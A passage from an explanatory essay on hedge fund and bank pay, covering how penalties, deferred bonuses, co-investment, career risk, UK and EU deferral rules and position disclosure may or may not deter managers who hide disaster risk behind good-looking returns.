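| $10 million | $6.9 million | $5.1 million |
| $20 million | Zero | Zero |
| $25 million | −$3.4 million | −$2.6 million |

The deposit costs the skilled manager money because they could have invested it privately and beaten the benchmark by 3% a year. Over ten years, a $10 million deposit costs them $6.9 million in forgone returns. The imitator has no better use for the money but faces a 26% chance of losing it. The deposit would have grown to $20 million by then, so the imitator's expected loss is $5.1 million.

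In every row, the imitator's expected gain is the skilled manager's gain divided by 1.344, the factor by which the skilled manager's fund outgrows the benchmark. Dividing by a positive number can't turn a gain into a loss, so any deposit large enough to keep out the imitator also keeps out the skilled manager. The limit here is $20 million because a skilled manager would earn as much by privately investing an amount equal to 20% of the fund as by taking 20% of the fund's gains.

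Foster and Young (2010) extend the argument to other forms of pay and find that an imitator can still capture a substantial share of the fees meant for skilled managers.

The exact match between the two managers depends on strong assumptions, one of which is that the imitator is indifferent to risk. With a deposit of $18 million, the skilled manager would gain $1.4 million for certain, while the imitator would have a 26% chance of losing $36 million. Many people would refuse that bet even though its average outcome is slightly positive, so a deposit just below the limit might deter them.

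The argument also assumes that skilled managers can use the same skill on their own money. A manager whose strategy needs a large fund or a staff of analysts would give up less by locking the deposit away, and might accept one big enough to deter imitators. But in practice skilled managers also have bad years, so they would risk losing the deposit, and many don't have $18 million to put down. Penalties can therefore help separate skilled managers from imitators in some cases, but not reliably.

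### When managers give up real skill for hidden bets

*Rewarding Trading Skills without Inducing Gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) studies a manager who may have real skill but can secretly place bets that are worth nothing on average. The manager and the investors both learn about this skill from the fund's returns. Investors add money until they expect no extra return after fees, so a better reputation brings a larger fund and higher pay.

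A manager is tempted to gamble when future pay rises faster and faster with the latest return. Suppose a return of zero would lead to $1 million in future fees, a return of 5% to $2 million, and a return of 10% to $5 million. A manager who could earn 5% for certain would average $3 million in future fees instead of $2 million by taking an even chance of 10% or zero.

In the model, three conditions make the temptation stronger. The first is that skilled managers earn high returns for the risk they take, because each good return then improves a manager's reputation more. The second is that skill still works in a much larger fund, which makes a good reputation worth more. The third is impatience. A lucky bet improves a reputation only for a while, and a manager who wants money soon cares less about what happens when the effect wears off.

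Makarov and Plantin let the manager make any kind of bet. In a simplified version of their model, the manager chooses to sell insurance against a disaster and adds some random variation to the premiums so that investors can't recognize the trade. A perfectly steady return would look suspicious by the doubt ratio described earlier.

Their model predicts that the managers most likely to gamble are those who looked very promising and then had disappointing returns. In Di Maggio's (2015) model, from *Fake Alphas, Tail Risk and Reputation Traps*, the most successful funds instead use their reputation to charge more and expose investors to tail risk. Poor performers may find it hard to attract money at all. These results are theoretical, but they give investors reason to be wary of both the most successful funds and those that disappoint after a promising start.

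In Makarov and Plantin's model, a high-water mark is enough to prevent gambling if investors never add or withdraw money in response to returns, but generally not if they do. The contract that works in that case defers the manager's pay to dates that change with the fund's cumulative performance. By then, later returns have revealed enough about the manager's skill that an earlier lucky bet no longer helps. How long this takes depends on the record so far, so a single fixed date could be too early for some managers and later than necessary for others. The promised amount also has to stay at least as high as what the manager could get elsewhere, or the manager would try to renegotiate.

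The apparent contradiction with Foster and Young comes from the two papers' different aims. Makarov and Plantin's manager initially knows no more about their own skill than the investors do, and the contract only has to stop that manager from gambling. Foster and Young's investors also face con artists who know they have no skill and would apply for any job that might pay. A contract without penalties still gives them a chance of being paid, even if it changes the payment dates.

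Makarov and Plantin's contract can run until a manager's skill becomes clear, while Foster and Young consider a fixed number of years. With a hidden ruin tail, skill can take decades to become clear. The flexible contract is therefore more promising for a manager with a long career ahead at a firm that expects to survive long enough to pay them than for one at a new hedge fund that may close in a few years.

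### Managers who invest their own money

Investors often like managers to have their own money in the fund. Foster and Young object that a manager can cancel out this stake by making opposite bets privately. Even if the contract could prevent that, the stake wouldn't cost an imitator anything on average. For example, $10 million invested in the benchmark becomes $20 million after ten years. In the imitator's fund, before fees, the same $10 million has a 74% chance of becoming $26.9 million and a 26% chance of becoming nothing, which also averages $20 million.

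A manager who dislikes risk would still see a big difference between these two outcomes. The deterrent should be strong if the $10 million is most of the manager's wealth and weak if it's a twentieth of it. It also works only on managers who understand the danger. Someone who has had several years without a major loss and believes in the strategy might be happy to invest everything.

*Role of managerial incentives and discretion in hedge fund performance* (Agarwal, Daniel and Naik) reports that funds performed better when their managers owned a larger share of them, and that the incentive fee rate by itself didn't explain performance. This is encouraging about co-investment in general, but it doesn't test for hidden ruin, because a fund that sells disaster insurance also performs well until the disaster. Managers with larger shares may also simply be those who did well in the past.

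### What happens to managers after a fund closes

A manager whose fund fails may lose more in later earnings than any contract could take back. In *Career Risk and Market Discipline in Asset Management*, Ellul, Pagano and Scognamiglio (2018) collected the job histories of 1,948 people who had worked for companies that run hedge funds and looked at what happened after a fund closed. They found these people in databases of active and closed funds and filled in their careers from online résumés and company websites.

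Top executives lost an average of about $200,000 in pay after a closure, but the loss depended heavily on how the fund had performed. Those whose fund had trailed its benchmark over the previous two years moved to lower-ranking jobs and lost $664,000 more than those whose fund had performed normally. Closures after normal performance did no lasting damage to careers, and middle-ranking employees didn't suffer in either case. Ellul and colleagues conclude that the losses came from damaged reputations, since a closure for other reasons would also have put people out of work.

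These pay figures are estimated from each person's job title and industry, so they leave out much of what a hedge fund owner can earn or lose. The sample may also omit both the most and the least successful managers, who have less reason to post a résumé. Ellul and colleagues think this makes the measured damage too small.

The study is good evidence that persistent poor performance hurts managers in the job market. A hidden ruin tail instead produces good returns followed by one enormous loss. If that loss is in the data, it could easily pull the two-year average below the benchmark. If the fund stopped reporting before the loss, its closure would seem to follow normal or even excellent performance. So we can't tell from these results how much a sudden collapse hurts a manager's job prospects.

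Punishing persistent poor performance can encourage hidden tail risk, as in the earlier models of managers who could lose their jobs, because a mediocre manager could sell disaster insurance to stay above the benchmark. Career penalties may offer even less protection in banks. Ellul and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which senior bankers who signed mortgage deals with large losses suffered no career setbacks, though a 2017 study of corporate lending found that managers did suffer setbacks after their loans went bad.

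If investors agreed to a *lockup*, which stops them from withdrawing their money for a set time, fund managers would be under less pressure to show quick results. In the model of *Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup*, a lockup lets a manager commit more money to long-term trades. But investors worry that the lockup will matter only if the manager is unskilled, because a skilled manager attracts new money that dilutes the original investors' stake. They therefore demand compensation in advance for the risk of being stuck with an unskilled manager.

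### Bonus rules for banks

Makarov and Plantin note that their contract resembles reforms that regulators and banks proposed after the financial crisis. Britain has recently relaxed its version. Under the old rules, some senior bankers had to wait seven years for the last of their deferred bonus, then another 6 to 12 months to sell any shares they received. The regulator originally proposed cutting the seven years to five and requiring four years for other staff whose work creates significant risk, according to the Bank of England's *PS21/25*.

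The final rules went further, setting a single four-year minimum deferral period for all these employees, including senior managers, according to A&O Shearman's *UK bankers remuneration reform significant flexibility unlocked*. Senior managers can also receive their deferred pay in instalments from the date of the award, instead of waiting three years for the first one. The rules took effect on October 16, 2025, and became mandatory on January 1, 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year. Banks could apply some changes earlier, including to bonuses already awarded but not yet paid.

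Suppose a senior banker's deferred bonus depends on a strategy with a hidden 1% monthly chance of ruin, and the bank cancels every unpaid instalment if ruin occurs. On average, the banker would receive 56% of the bonus if it is paid in five equal yearly instalments starting in year three, and 75% if it is paid in four starting in year one. If the chance of ruin is 0.1% a month, these averages rise to 94% and 97%.

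Shortening the wait therefore considerably weakens the deterrent against disasters that happen every few years. It makes little difference for much rarer ones, because even seven years was too short to deter them. It also doesn't affect bonuses that the bank pays immediately.

The Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* strongly encourages banks to consider failures of risk management as well as successes when setting bonuses. This could discourage strategies with hidden tails before a loss occurs, but only if someone at the bank notices the risk.

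The European Union has kept a longer minimum deferral period for some senior bankers. Its Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to defer at least 40% of a bonus, or 60% of a particularly large one. The deferral lasts at least four years, or at least five for senior managers at significant banks. Banks must also be able to cancel or recover bonuses, up to the full amount. Small banks and employees with small bonuses can be exempt from deferral.

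Ma, Tang and Gómez (2016), in *Portfolio Manager Compensation and Mutual Fund Performance*, found that mutual funds did better when their managers' pay depended explicitly on performance, especially over a longer period. But the study concerns fund returns, so it has the same limitation as the evidence on co-investment. To learn whether deferral reduces rare disasters, a regulator would need to compare how often they happen under different rules, which is hard because there are so few.

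### What positions reveal

As an alternative to deferred pay, Young proposed that investors insist on knowing what risks a fund is taking. In Oz's case, this would expose the scheme before the fund reported its first return.

Investors can learn as much from a fund's positions as from decades of returns. In the earlier example with nine imitators for every skilled manager, a manager with a clean ten-year record had only a 13% chance of being skilled. If investors could also examine each fund's positions, and this exposed 90% of the imitators without wrongly rejecting anyone skilled, the chance that a remaining manager was skilled would rise to 60%. Without the examination, investors would need about 78 more years of clean returns to be equally confident. If the examination exposed only half of the imitators, the chance would rise to 23%.

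Foster and Young conclude that skilled managers need some way other than their track records to stand out, which gives them a reason to disclose their strategies. But disclosure can also reduce their profits by letting rivals copy them. If a strategy can earn a total of $3 million a year and rivals put as much money into it as the original manager, the manager's share may fall to $1.5 million. An imitator has no profitable strategy to protect, but disclosure would reveal that the imitator's strategy is worthless.

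Reporting positions late makes them harder to copy but also less informative. An option with a term of one to three months, like those in Lo's example, can be sold and expire between two quarterly reports. Alternatively, an independent firm could see all the fund's positions and tell investors only how much the fund could lose in various conditions. This protects the manager's ideas better, but investors must rely on the firm's judgment and choice of conditions.

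Even a complete and current list of positions can be hard to interpret. Foster and Young explain how a manager could build Oz's all-or-nothing bet from ordinary options. Suppose Oz wants to owe $1 million if a stock index ends the year above 5,000. Oz can sell 100,000 call options that pay $1 for each point the index ends above 5,000, and buy 100,000 that pay $1 for each point above 5,010. If the index ends above 5,010, Oz loses $10 on each pair, or $1 million in total. A summary that subtracted options bought from options sold would show a position of zero.

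Lo's fund that imitated put sales by trading shares would be even harder to detect. Foster and Young think it is extremely difficult to design a risk measure that managers can't get around with options and similar contracts.

Investors can make a fund easier to understand by restricting what it may own. *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility* (He and Xiong, 2008) explains why many institutions confine managers to a particular market. Giving a manager more freedom weakens the link between the fund's performance and the manager's effort, and the problem is worse when the other available investments have negative skew. A fund that could only buy shares, without borrowing or using options, couldn't make Oz's trade and would find Lo's much harder to copy. These limits would also exclude a manager whose real skill was in trading options.
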